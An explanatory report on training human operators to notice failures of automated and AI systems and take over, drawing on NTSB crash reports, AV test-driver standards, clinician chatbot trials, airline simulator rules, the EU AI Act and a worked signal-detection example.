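# Training operators to recognise AI failures and take over: the evidence that it improves safety

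## What operators are trained for and how the results are measured

A growing number of people work as operators. They supervise an automated or AI system that does most of a task, and they can overrule it. For example, a radiologist may read scans with a program that marks suspicious areas, or an agent in a control centre may look after several driverless cars. Employers train operators to use the system and, increasingly, to recognise when it is going wrong and take over. Researchers have studied this kind of training for decades, mostly with conventional automation such as autopilots and alarms, and more recently with AI.

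A crash in Texas illustrates the task. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 10 in San Antonio using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free mode. The software steers and controls the speed, and the driver has to watch the road and step in when the software fails. A Honda was stopped in the lane ahead. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the software nor the Ford's driver had braked or steered away.

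The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated that the driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles*, 2026). He spent most of the last five seconds looking at the screen that showed his route. (The report gives his total time looking ahead in those five seconds as at most 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another.) A motorist ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

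The Ford's driver was a private motorist using BlueCruise, which the NTSB calls partial driving automation. But he had to do what operators are trained to do, which is to notice that the software interpreting camera and radar data had missed something.

### The steps of a handover

A handover is the passing of a task from the system to the human, whether the system requests it or the human decides on it. Research on driving uses the word takeover. The operator has five things to do:

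1. Notice that something is wrong. In San Antonio this meant seeing the Honda grow larger in the windscreen while the Ford held its speed.
2. Diagnose the problem. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention this. A driver who saw the Honda might still have waited for the car to brake.
3. Decide whether to step in, and how: brake, or change lanes.
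4. Take over, by pressing the pedal or turning the wheel. In an office or a hospital this may only mean rejecting a recommendation.
5. Stabilise the situation, so that the car stays under control after the manoeuvre and does not end up in somebody else's path.

The driver in San Antonio failed at the first step, but other operators fail at later ones. On 12 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and its software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. This was not a full handover, because the agent gave advice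 and did not take control. The software had already pointed out the difficulty, so the agent's error was in diagnosing it, not in failing to notice it.

The last step went wrong in another Austin case, from July 2025. A safety monitor in a Tesla robotaxi asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, and drove the car over the kerb into a metal fence. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports this, citing TechCrunch's reading of federal crash data. Someone had already noticed a problem and the operator had already taken over before the crash, so training in spotting failures would not by itself have helped this operator.

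The operator also has to complete all five steps within the same few seconds. A similar crash happened in Philadelphia eight days after the one in San Antonio. The NTSB found that, assuming no other traffic blocked the view, the driver could have seen the stopped cars for about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed of 71 mph, or 7.9 seconds at the posted limit of 45 mph.

### Terms for failures and for reliance

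A failure indicator is an observable sign that a system's output or behaviour may be wrong, or that the system is leaving the conditions it was built for. The growing image of the Honda was a failure indicator. In an office, an indicator might be a summary that cites a document nobody can find.

A failure is called announced if the system warns of it, as when cruise control switches itself off with a chime because it can no longer see the lane markings, and silent if the system gives no warning. The failure in San Antonio was probably silent, but the module that would have stored a collision warning saved nothing from the crash. The driver recalled no alerts, but his memory is weak evidence, because the car's data show two in the last half minute before the crash. Those alerts told him to look at the road and did not concern the Honda.

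Earlier in the same trip, the software had twice signalled that it was leaving hands-free mode and that he should hold the wheel. Both times he had his hands on it within two seconds, so he would have scored well on a test consisting only of prompts.

Two further terms describe human failures. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, as when a driver reads a map for long stretches because the car has always braked before. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A pharmacist shows automation bias if she looks only at the output of a program that flags dangerous drug combinations and stops checking the patient's chart. This can lead her to act on wrong advice, for instance by withholding a drug that the program flagged by mistake, which is a commission error. She makes an omission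 error if she lets a dangerous combination through because no flag appeared.

Writers do not strictly distinguish these terms. The NTSB uses "overreliance" for the San Antonio driver's conduct and notes that others call it misuse or automation bias, depending on the situation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of experiments, treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that experts show it as well as beginners. They also claim that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. However, the review predates today's AI systems, and training that fails to prevent a bias could still reduce it.

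Training aims for appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. For example, a loan officer relies on a program appropriately when she accepts nine sound recommendations and rejects a tenth in which the program has misread the applicant's income. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

Agreement with the system is a poor measure of an operator's judgement. An operator who accepts everything from a program that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without having judged anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and describes a common way to avoid this problem. Participants give their own answer, see the advice, then give a final answer. Researchers can then check whether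 participants who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong, and whether those who were wrong switched when the AI was right. Cases in which both were right from the start don't help measure judgement. Twenty of the 22 experiments used some form of this procedure. Twenty also used novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers, so the method is better established than its results are for professionals. Many operators also never record their own answer at work before they see the system's.

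### Four levels of evaluation

In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in workplace training, proposed judging a course at four levels: the trainees' reactions, what they have learned, how they behave afterwards, and the results for the organisation. His scheme is still widely used. Applying it to operators requires separate evidence on whether they found the course useful, whether they know how the system fails, whether they check it and take over when they should, and whether fewer people come to harm.

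Favourable reactions are the easiest training result to collect, but a trainee can enjoy a simulator session and leave with more confidence and no more skill. Similarly, in research on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis report that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the system appropriately.

Operators can also know how a system works and still not act on that knowledge. The driver in San Antonio failed to pay attention, although the NTSB cites evidence that he understood what BlueCruise did and where its limits lay. He could perhaps have passed a written test on it, though he would be unlikely to get a question on the 65 mph cut-off right, given the manual.

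The link between operators' behaviour and safety is less obvious. An operator may take over more often but do it badly, as the remote operator did in the Tesla case, or take over when the system was right. A failure may also leave too little time for anyone to act. Serious incidents are so rare at most workplaces that few studies can count them.

Kirkpatrick's third level is behaviour on the job, but most experiments observe behaviour in a test, which usually contains far more failures than a working day. The NTSB cites two laboratory experiments with short clips of road scenes, neither of them about automation. People could recognise a hazard from a glimpse of less than half a second when half of the scenes contained one, but they missed sudden and obvious hazards in 57% of trials when only 1% did. An operator who catches most failures in a simulator session full of them may therefore catch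 a much smaller share of those that occur in an ordinary week.

### Randomised training and training for everybody

If a company trains all its remote agents in January and counts fewer mistakes in February, the training may have helped, but the software may also have improved, the agents may have gained experience, or January may have been an unusually bad month. For example, Waymo notified the regulator of a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025, in the middle of the period when the Austin school district was reporting its cars for school-bus incidents. If Waymo had also retrained every agent that month, nobody could have told from the number of incidents which measure had worked.

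A study that randomises training avoids this. The researchers randomly choose who takes the course, or who takes it first, and compare the groups over the same weeks. With enough people in each group, differences in experience, motivation and software tend to even out, so the remaining difference in results is the effect of the course. If colleagues are likely to pass on what they have learned, it is better to randomise whole sites or shifts.

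In some experiments, researchers train all participants and then randomise something else, such as the type of warning or the moment at which the system fails. These experiments may provide useful evidence about warnings, but they are easy to misread as tests of training. They show only how trained people behave, because they have no untrained group for comparison.

Randomisation also doesn't change which outcome a study measures. If the only measure is a quiz, even a perfectly randomised study can show an effect only on knowledge.

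### A worked example with 1,000 recommendations

Even a randomised study of behaviour can mislead if it counts only one kind of error. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An operator reviews them all before taking a course on AI errors, then reviews a comparable set afterwards. Assume that she reaches the right decision whenever she overrules a wrong recommendation, and a wrong decision whenever she overrules a right one.

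| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught (of 50) | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong recommendations missed | 30 | 15 |
| Right recommendations overruled (of 950) | 10 | 60 |
| Total wrong decisions | 40 | 75 |

It would be true to report that her detection rate has risen from 40% to 70%, but her total number of errors has nearly doubled. The system would have made 50 errors without an operator, so she reduced errors before the course and now adds to them. The detection rate alone cannot measure safety, because it leaves out the 950 cases in which the system was right.

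Of the 22 published experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance without a measure called under-reliance.

The two counts together also show whether the operator has become better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones or just readier to call a recommendation wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures these separately. Its measure of ability, d′, is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Before the course, the operator's hit rate is 20/50 and her false-alarm rate is 10/950, which gives −0.253 + 2.307 = 2.054. Afterwards, the rates are 35/50 and 60/950, which gives 0.524 + 1.529 = 2.053. On this measure, the course has made her more suspicious of all recommendations without improving her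 ability to tell wrong ones from right ones.

Greater suspicion may still be worthwhile, because the two errors seldom do equal harm. If a missed error does harm M and a wrongful overruling does harm F, the total harm is 30M + 10F before training and 15M + 60F after it. Training therefore reduces the total when 15M exceeds 50F, which means a missed error must do more than three and a third times as much harm as a wrongful overruling. In cancer screening, where a miss can mean a late diagnosis and a needless overruling perhaps one more scan, M might be ten times F. With F set at 1, the total then falls from 310 to 210, even though the number of errors nearly doubles. At a plant where needless shutdowns are themselves dangerous and a missed fault does only twice as much harm, the same training raises the total from 70 to 90.

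## What training programmes teach about failure signs and handover

Companies that develop driverless cars test them on public roads with a person behind the wheel, who watches the software and takes over when it makes a mistake. The industry calls this person a fallback test driver or safety driver. Few other operators have such a detailed public syllabus. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme of the engineering association SAE, published it as a voluntary *Best Practice* that describes how companies should select, train and re-examine these drivers (AVSC, 2019).

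The practice covers prototypes of cars meant to drive themselves without human help, which are Levels 4 and 5 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5. It does not apply to private motorists like the Ford driver in San Antonio, whose car had only partial automation.

### Test drivers, from selection to refresher courses

Applicants need at least three years' driving experience and no serious traffic violation in the last three years. They take a basic driving test and a drug test, and the company checks their criminal record. It then uses interviews and questionnaires to assess what AVSC calls a safety mindset. A suitable candidate is interested in new technology without being naively confident in it, and expects the car to fail. This matters because, as AVSC points out, failures become rarer as the software improves, so the driver has to stay alert for longer between them. But an interview can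 only show the attitude someone has when they start the job, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners.

Training starts with manual driving. On a closed course, trainees practise braking, making evasive manoeuvres and keeping control of the car afterwards. This prepares them for the last step of a handover, stabilising the situation. They also learn techniques for staying alert and for noticing when their attention has slipped. Later they drive manually in the kind of area where the automated car will operate, and deal with merging traffic, blind spots and aggressive road users. They must pass a written exam and demonstrate their driving to an experienced instructor before they move on to the automated system.

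In the classroom, trainees learn which sensors the car has, what each one contributes to detecting objects, and where each is weak. AVSC wants drivers to adjust their trust as conditions change. For example, a driver who knows that low sun can blind a camera has a reason to watch traffic lights more closely at dusk. The course also covers the limits of the car's control and behaviour, so that drivers can anticipate an error and take over before it becomes dangerous. Trainees also learn how to tell whether the system is on, because if a driver wrongly believes it is steering, nobody may be in control.

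AVSC recommends two-person crews in early testing, so the classroom course covers communication. The co-driver can take notes and monitor the system's status while the driver watches the road, and either may raise a concern.

The trainees then return to the closed course in the automated car. They start with scripted scenes with actors, in which the instructors know what the car will do. This teaches the trainees how the car normally behaves, so that they can recognise abnormal behaviour. The instructors then use fault injection, which means deliberately causing a system fault during training or testing. They set up situations that the software cannot handle, so that the trainee has to intervene, and then run the car in a degraded state, for instance with a sensor disabled. Researchers use the term "failure-exposure training" for practice with actual or simulated failures. Companies may use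 a driving simulator for scenarios in which somebody could get hurt, although AVSC notes that simulators cannot fully reproduce the feel of driving. Random exercises throughout this stage test whether the trainee is paying attention.

Trainees who pass another written test and an assessment on the closed course may go on public roads. They may begin as a co-driver or passenger, and experienced staff verify their skills in increasingly complex traffic. AVSC rules out fault-injection tests on public roads, so trainees meet only real failures there, and there may be very few of these if the software is good.

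AVSC recommends that companies re-examine drivers periodically, with a driving test and a written test on the car's current hardware and software. Refresher training returns drivers to the closed course to practise responding to injected faults and making evasive manoeuvres, because they rarely use these skills in ordinary road tests. Remedial training is for drivers whose skills have declined, and may also follow an infraction or a long absence. AVSC sets no interval for refresher or remedial training, and no number of hours for any stage of the syllabus.

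It is more exact about briefings, stating that managers should tell crews at least once a day what has changed in the software since their last test and which limitations are known. What a driver learned in March about how the car fails may be out of date by June, so these briefings could matter as much as the original course. They would also be the place to mention limits such as the 65 mph cut-off in Ford's cruise control.

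Under the AVSC practice, trainees must pass tests and demonstrate skill, but companies do not have to show that training reduces incidents. AVSC comes close to asking for this when it advises companies to evaluate training by "trainee reaction, learning, behavior, and outcomes", which are Kirkpatrick's four levels almost word for word. It suggests using audits, trainee feedback and performance reviews, but none of these would show what the course had changed unless the company also had a comparison group. The data for a better evaluation should exist, because crews are supposed to document every unplanned intervention and its outcome after each trip.

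### SAE J3018 and a certificate for individual drivers

SAE has its own standard for road tests, J3018. The first version, from 2015, largely left out the test driver, according to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. SAE revised the standard in 2019, the year after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Under the revision, drivers of early prototypes, who have to intervene often, should learn emergency handling and evasive driving, while drivers of more mature cars need different skills.

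The current version is SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). It incorporates material from the AVSC practice and was raised from an information report to a recommended practice. It also covers Level 3, at which a car drives itself under certain conditions but may ask a human to take over. AVSC had left that level out, even though it is the one at which such requests are part of the design.

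J3018 also includes rules for the test driver's organisation. SAE International recommends pairing novices with experienced testers so the novices can learn how to react in various situations. Managers should explain software updates that affect the car's performance, and testers should report unexpected behaviour consistently enough for engineers to trace its cause. Nobody should adjust the software during a drive until a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable.

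The standard, J3018, does not cover remote driving. SAE International explained in 2020 that "too little is published or known about this type of testing" for even preliminary guidance. J3018 therefore does not apply to a remote operator like the one in the Tesla crash or to remote agents like Waymo's.

J3018 is mainly a standard for training and procedure. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), a post on a blog about autonomous vehicles, recommends it to every company that tests on public roads, but criticises it for including little measurement of whether safety drivers reduce risk. According to the post, J3018 seems to be based on the assumption that training makes road tests acceptably safe. This criticism is fair, because even the monitoring that J3018 includes may show only that a driver is looking at the road, and a driver who is looking can still react too late.

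Since July 2026, test drivers have also been able to obtain a personal certificate under J3300/3, SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026). It is an endorsement that builds on a general driving certificate, J3300. The general exam tests skills such as cornering, accelerating and braking. Examiners judge the candidate's safety, control, consistency, pace and behaviour, and there are four levels of expertise, according to the U.S. Army's *Can you recover a car that is in a skid?* For the endorsement, a certified examiner tests the candidate's skill as a fallback driver, and an independent administrator keeps the record.

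J3300/3 calls for drivers to demonstrate skill rather than just attend training. SAE International sells the 17-page document, and the public summary doesn't list the exercises or the pass marks. An employer who has read only the summary cannot tell whether a certified driver has ever had to catch a fault that came without warning. Drivers can keep the certificate when they change jobs because it isn't tied to a particular car. But each system fails in its own way, so a new employer would still have to teach them the weaknesses of its own software.

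### Physicians who consult a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a much shorter course, lasting 20 hours, that physicians in Pakistan took before they joined a trial of diagnosis with ChatGPT. The course covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to phrase requests to them (prompt engineering), and how to evaluate their output critically. Prompt engineering helps a physician get a better answer, but only the training in critical evaluation deals directly with recognising a bad one.

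The trial's summary does not show how the 20 hours were divided between lectures and practice. The entry conditions for a later trial by the same group, which Syfrah reproduces, require at least 10 hours of instruction on ChatGPT or a comparable model, with hands-on practice in prompt engineering and evaluating content.

The 44 participants in the first trial had to have completed the course, but the summary mentions no exam at the end of it. The researchers then tested the physicians with seeded errors, which are known errors placed among ordinary cases to see whether the operator catches them. In one group, three of the six cases came with wrong advice from ChatGPT, and these physicians diagnosed less accurately than those who received sound advice. The seeded errors were part of the trial, and nothing in the published list of course topics indicates that the physicians had practised on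 such cases beforehand.

The University of Nebraska Medical Center offers clinicians a curriculum that concentrates on concepts and critical appraisal, without programming. Participants learn that an AI system's performance depends on data quality, context and time, and that failures often arise from people and organisations as well as from the model. This could help them predict, for example, that a program developed on one hospital's patients may do worse at another hospital, or at the same one five years later. It is less clear that the training would help a tired physician notice a wrong answer on the screen.

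*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that involved more practice. After an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students worked in a web application with a built-in chatbot, where they could try out what the lecturer had told them.

### Airline pilots and false airspeed readings

Aviation has an older training programme, which covers conventional automation. Section 121.423 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations requires airlines to have their pilots practise flying by hand in an advanced flight simulator during several abnormal situations, including the loss of reliable airspeed.

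Aircraft measure airspeed with external probes, which ice can block. The autopilot may then switch itself off, which alerts the pilots, but the displays can also show a false speed before any warning appears. Two good signs of failure in that case are displays that disagree with each other and a speed that does not fit the aircraft's pitch and engine power. The pilots then have to disregard the faulty display and keep the aircraft stable by setting suitable pitch and power. An exercise on this failure can therefore include all five steps of a handover, from noticing the fault to stabilising the flight.

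Airlines repeat this training. Under section 121.441, captains must also pass a general proficiency check every 12 months and complete either a second check or an approved simulator course in between. Captains have to demonstrate skill in the check, but not necessarily in dealing with false airspeed readings. Neither section requires an airline to show that its training has reduced incidents.

### Failure signs, silent failures and practice compared

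The programmes differ most in how much of a failure the trainee actually experiences.

| Programme | Failure signs taught | Silent failures in training | Handover | Repetition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVSC practice, partly adopted in J3018 | Limits of sensors, control and behaviour; effects of a degraded system | Likely, but not specified | Practised on a closed course, then supervised on the road | Periodic, with no fixed interval; daily briefings | Written tests and demonstrated skill |
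| J3300/3 certificate | Not in the public summary | Not in the public summary | Examined | Not in the public summary | Demonstrated skill |
| Physicians' course in Pakistan | Critical evaluation of output in general | Not mentioned | Rejecting advice; practice not described | None mentioned | Completion |
| US airline training | False airspeed, among other abnormal situations | Possible, depending on the scenario | Flown by hand in a simulator | Recurrent training and regular checks | Practice, plus a general skills check |

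In the classroom, test drivers learn mostly about the causes of failure. A driver who knows that heavy rain weakens a sensor knows when to be careful. A failure indicator is something more concrete, such as a car that keeps its speed as a cyclist pulls out ahead. Trainees presumably learn such indicators on the closed course, by comparing the scripted scenes with those the software cannot handle. AVSC does not provide a general list of them. This is understandable, since the cars differ and their software keeps changing, but it means two companies can follow the same practice and teach quite different signs.

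The practice also does not distinguish announced failures from silent ones. Failures may well be silent when a situation is beyond the software's abilities, because software that has not detected an obstacle cannot warn of it. A company could inject only faults that set off an alarm and still claim to have done fault-injection training. Its drivers, like the driver in San Antonio, might respond well to prompts and still miss a stationary car. A more demanding exercise would leave some faults unannounced and mix them with long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

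For the physicians, failures are usually silent. ChatGPT can present a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, a danger that NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls a "fluency trap". Physicians therefore have to look for signs of failure in the content, such as a symptom that is not in the patient's notes or a diagnosis that doesn't account for a test result. A course could teach these signs with marked examples. But a subject called critical evaluation might equally consist only of a warning that chatbots make mistakes, which would give physicians a reason to be suspicious without teaching them what to look for.

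Handover also requires different skills in different jobs. A test driver needs car control and a pilot needs practice in manual flying, so a course that only described the manoeuvre would not be enough. A physician can reject a recommendation without any manual skill, but she needs her own diagnosis to replace it, which depends far more on medical training than on 20 hours of instruction about AI.

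Repeating training matters because people lose skills they do not use. Retention is the share of a trained skill that remains after a given time. Airlines repeat training at fixed intervals, AVSC leaves the timing to each company, and the description of the physicians' course mentions no refresher. A chatbot course can also go out of date, because a new version of the chatbot may make fewer of the mistakes the trainer demonstrated and more of some other kind.

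### Training duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, includes two kinds of duty related to training. One concerns general knowledge of AI and applies to all AI systems. The other concerns the people who oversee high-risk systems, such as those used to assess loan applicants. In July 2026, the EU amended the wording of the first and the starting date of the second.

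The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), the original version of the article, required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures from 2 February 2025 to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. AI literacy means roughly the knowledge and skills people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the earlier AI literacy duty with a weaker one, in force since 27 July 2026. Organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff and of others who work with AI systems on their behalf. They still have to consider what these people already know and the context in which they use the system. But the article now states explicitly that no organisation has to guarantee a specific level of literacy for any individual.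 The legislators reasoned that strict obligations did not suit every type of organisation and burdened smaller enterprises in particular.

The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new duty as a binding "obligation of means", which requires a company to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result. Article 4 does not prescribe an exam or mention practice with failures. It does not require a course either, since other measures could also support literacy. It sets no number of hours, so the physicians' 20 hours would be more than it requires.

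Articles 14 and 26 come closer to operator training. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. The provider's duty is to supply a suitable system, although the list resembles a syllabus for operators. A company could therefore comply and still sell its system to a customer whose staff had never practised stopping it.

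Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Authority matters because a loan officer who can spot a wrong recommendation but may not reverse it cannot take over. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two people with such competence, training and authority to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

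Neither Article 4 nor Article 26 defines how much competence is necessary or how to prove it. Article 26 is stricter because training is not enough if the person remains incompetent, but it does not require a test or a demonstration of skill. Organisations must report serious incidents with high-risk systems, but they need not show that training has made such incidents rarer. The European Union has instructed the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both articles, which may make the standard clearer.

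The 2026 amendments left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed them. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including the assessment of loan applicants. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that starts using an AI system to assess loan applicants before 2 December 2027 could therefore use it for years without any duty under Article 26 to train the people who oversee it.

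## Three views of what training can achieve

The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't define competence, and researchers disagree about how much of it a course can provide. Some expect training to work if operators practise on real failures (the exposure view). Others believe that automation bias comes from how people divide their attention, so safety has to come from system design (the design view). A third group objects to teaching operators to be suspicious, because suspicious operators also reject good advice (the calibration view).

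### The exposure view

Researchers who study plant operators and airline pilots developed this view, mostly with conventional automation in mind. The argument runs as follows:

1. Operators judge a system mainly by their own experience of it.
2. A system good enough for daily use rarely fails, so their experience is a long run of successes.
3. After such a run, they check less than they should.
4. Failures in training break the run, so operators who have met some will check more.

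A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. Suppose a pharmacist has watched a program handle 300 prescriptions correctly. A program that was wrong 1% of the time would produce such a run about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so she can't confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. Over 50,000 prescriptions, that would mean almost 500 errors. Few of the 300 prescriptions may also have been for the unusual patients for whom the program does worst.

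The run can also sustain itself, because if she stops checking, she no longer sees the program's silent failures, and its record looks perfect to her even when it is not. A lecture might tell her how often the program fails, but it would not change the record she sees.

Some users of AI reason in a similar way. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* covers software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. One clinician had seen it add false findings, such as a "euphoric" mood that nobody had shown. Another comment was that imperfect accuracy was good because people would otherwise trust the software "after ten, twenty sessions" and rely on it too much. This is an opinion, not a measurement of how carefully anyone checked the notes. It also assumes that users notice the errors, which an instructor can ensure in training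 by revealing them afterwards.

Under the exposure view, practice must also be unpredictable and varied. Pilots' regular checks use standard scenarios, and the training for them can be equally predictable. Supporters of the view fear that this produces skills that work in the familiar exercise but not in a real emergency. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail doesn't have to notice the failure and has little to diagnose, so he practises only the later steps of a handover.

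Supporters propose three changes. Instructors would withhold information about the coming fault. They would vary details such as the wind or the timing of the fault from run to run, so that trainees learn which features matter. They would also mix different kinds of fault, so that trainees have to work out which response fits instead of repeating the last one. A course for physicians could do the same with chatbot answers. Some answers might contain an invented symptom, others might overlook a test result, and many would be correct, but the physicians would not be told how many were wrong.

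No course can cover every possible failure, so the exposure view depends on new failures having something in common with the practised ones. It also depends on the training's effect lasting, because the operator starts seeing the AI succeed repeatedly again on her first day back at work.

### The design view

The main source for the design view is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They trace the bias to operators having to divide their attention between checking the automated system and doing their other tasks.

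Experts show the bias too, which ignorance can't easily explain. If the bias comes from how people allocate attention, a course that adds knowledge won't remove it.

Knowing how often the program fails might not be enough. Suppose the pharmacist handles 200 prescriptions in an eight-hour shift, the program is wrong about one of them, and a full check takes two minutes. Checking every prescription would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. She may know that there is about one error per shift and still not have time to look for it.

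According to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias also affects teams, so adding a second person is not sure to prevent it. This is a reason for caution about the two-person crews that AVSC recommends for early road tests, since each person may assume that the other is watching. The AI Act's rule for biometric matches partly guards against this by requiring two people to verify the match separately.

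Parasuraman and Manzey's model attributes complacency and automation bias to the interaction of personal, situational and automation-related characteristics. Training addresses the personal ones. Employers decide how much other work the operator has, and developers decide how the system presents its advice, so supporters of the design view look to employers and developers for remedies.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has since applied similar reasoning to AI. It warns that the human-in-the-loop model, in which a person reviews the AI's output, relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Because AI is still fairly new in healthcare, AHRQ draws on research into how people respond to automated systems.

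Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe a problem that can remain even when the operator is paying attention. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's output, the patient may receive unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient may be harmed if the AI was right. She has already noticed the possible error, so a course on failure indicators would not help her much. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe.

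The word "cannot" in the 2010 review is still very strong, because experiments can show that particular courses failed but not that every possible course will. Even if training does fail, design may fail too. A new warning on the screen, for instance, needs some of the same attention the operator is already short of.

### The calibration view

In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the operator caught more errors after her course but made nearly twice as many wrong decisions in total. Supporters of the calibration view, who take this risk seriously, argue that the aim is a correct final decision and that a human check improves the decision only under certain conditions. In their view, training should therefore teach operators to recognise those conditions, not to be suspicious of AI in general.

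Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who have also criticised the trial of physicians in Pakistan, proposed a framework for this in 2026. Its two dimensions are the relative accuracy of the human and the AI, and how much their errors differ.

A numerical example shows why the second dimension matters. Suppose a physician and an AI system each answer yes or no in 1,000 cases. The AI is wrong in 50 and the physician in 100. Whenever they disagree, they ask a specialist, who is always right.

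- If the physician's 100 errors include all 50 of the AI's, the two disagree in only 50 cases, and the AI is right in every one. The specialist confirms the AI's answers, and nobody notices the 50 errors they share.
- If they have no errors in common, they disagree in 150 cases. The specialist settles all of them, and no errors remain.

The physician is 90% accurate either way, but she helps only if her errors differ from the AI's, and only by drawing attention to the disagreement. If she overruled the AI every time they disagreed, the final decisions would be her own, with 100 errors, twice as many as the AI would have made alone.

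The table shows one way to divide the framework's two dimensions into four zones, with the lesson for an operator in each.

| Zone | Relative accuracy | Errors | What to teach the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-dominant | Operator clearly better | Less important | Decide independently, use the AI as a reason to look again, and overrule it when its output does not hold up |
| AI-dominant | AI clearly better | Less important | Usually follow the AI, and learn which conditions it was not built for |
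| Similar accuracy, different errors | Close | Mostly different | Form an answer before seeing the AI's, and seek more evidence when the two disagree |
| Similar accuracy, shared errors | Close | Mostly the same | Do not treat agreement as confirmation, and look for independent information |

Emergency brain scans seem to belong in the human-dominant zone. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared several AI services with radiologists at detecting bleeding inside the skull. The AI services missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists missed 12 and raised 4. These figures imply that more than one in five of the AI's alarms was false. The radiologists could see the AI's output, which may have improved their results. Still, an operator who works with such a system would benefit from some suspicion of its alarms and needs to be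 ready to reject them.

In the AI-dominant zone, by contrast, human attempts to correct the AI's errors would probably make the results worse. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 argues that once AI consistently outperforms humans, it also outperforms humans and AI working together. The essay presents this as a possibility for some parts of healthcare in the next few years, so it does not justify telling today's physicians to stop checking.

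*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that most language models were more accurate than the average physician, but that adding one physician's diagnoses to a model's could still improve the result. Depending on the model, the AI failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those. This doesn't necessarily contradict the JAMA essay, because combining two sets of diagnoses is different from giving the physician the final decision, which allows her to discard the AI's correct answer.

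Disagreements are hardest to resolve when neither side is clearly better. *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* compared radiologists with an AI model that judged how far a tumour had spread through the bowel wall. The two agreed on 35 of 46 patients and were right about 33 of them. Judging by the error counts, the radiologists were right in 5 of the 11 disagreements, the AI in 4, and neither in 2. Always trusting either side would therefore have failed in more than half of the disagreements. The researchers suggest further review or an MRI scan in such cases. Seven of the radiologists' eight errors overestimated the tumour's stage. A course could tell radiologists about this tendency, though it is a pattern in their own mistakes and not the AI's.

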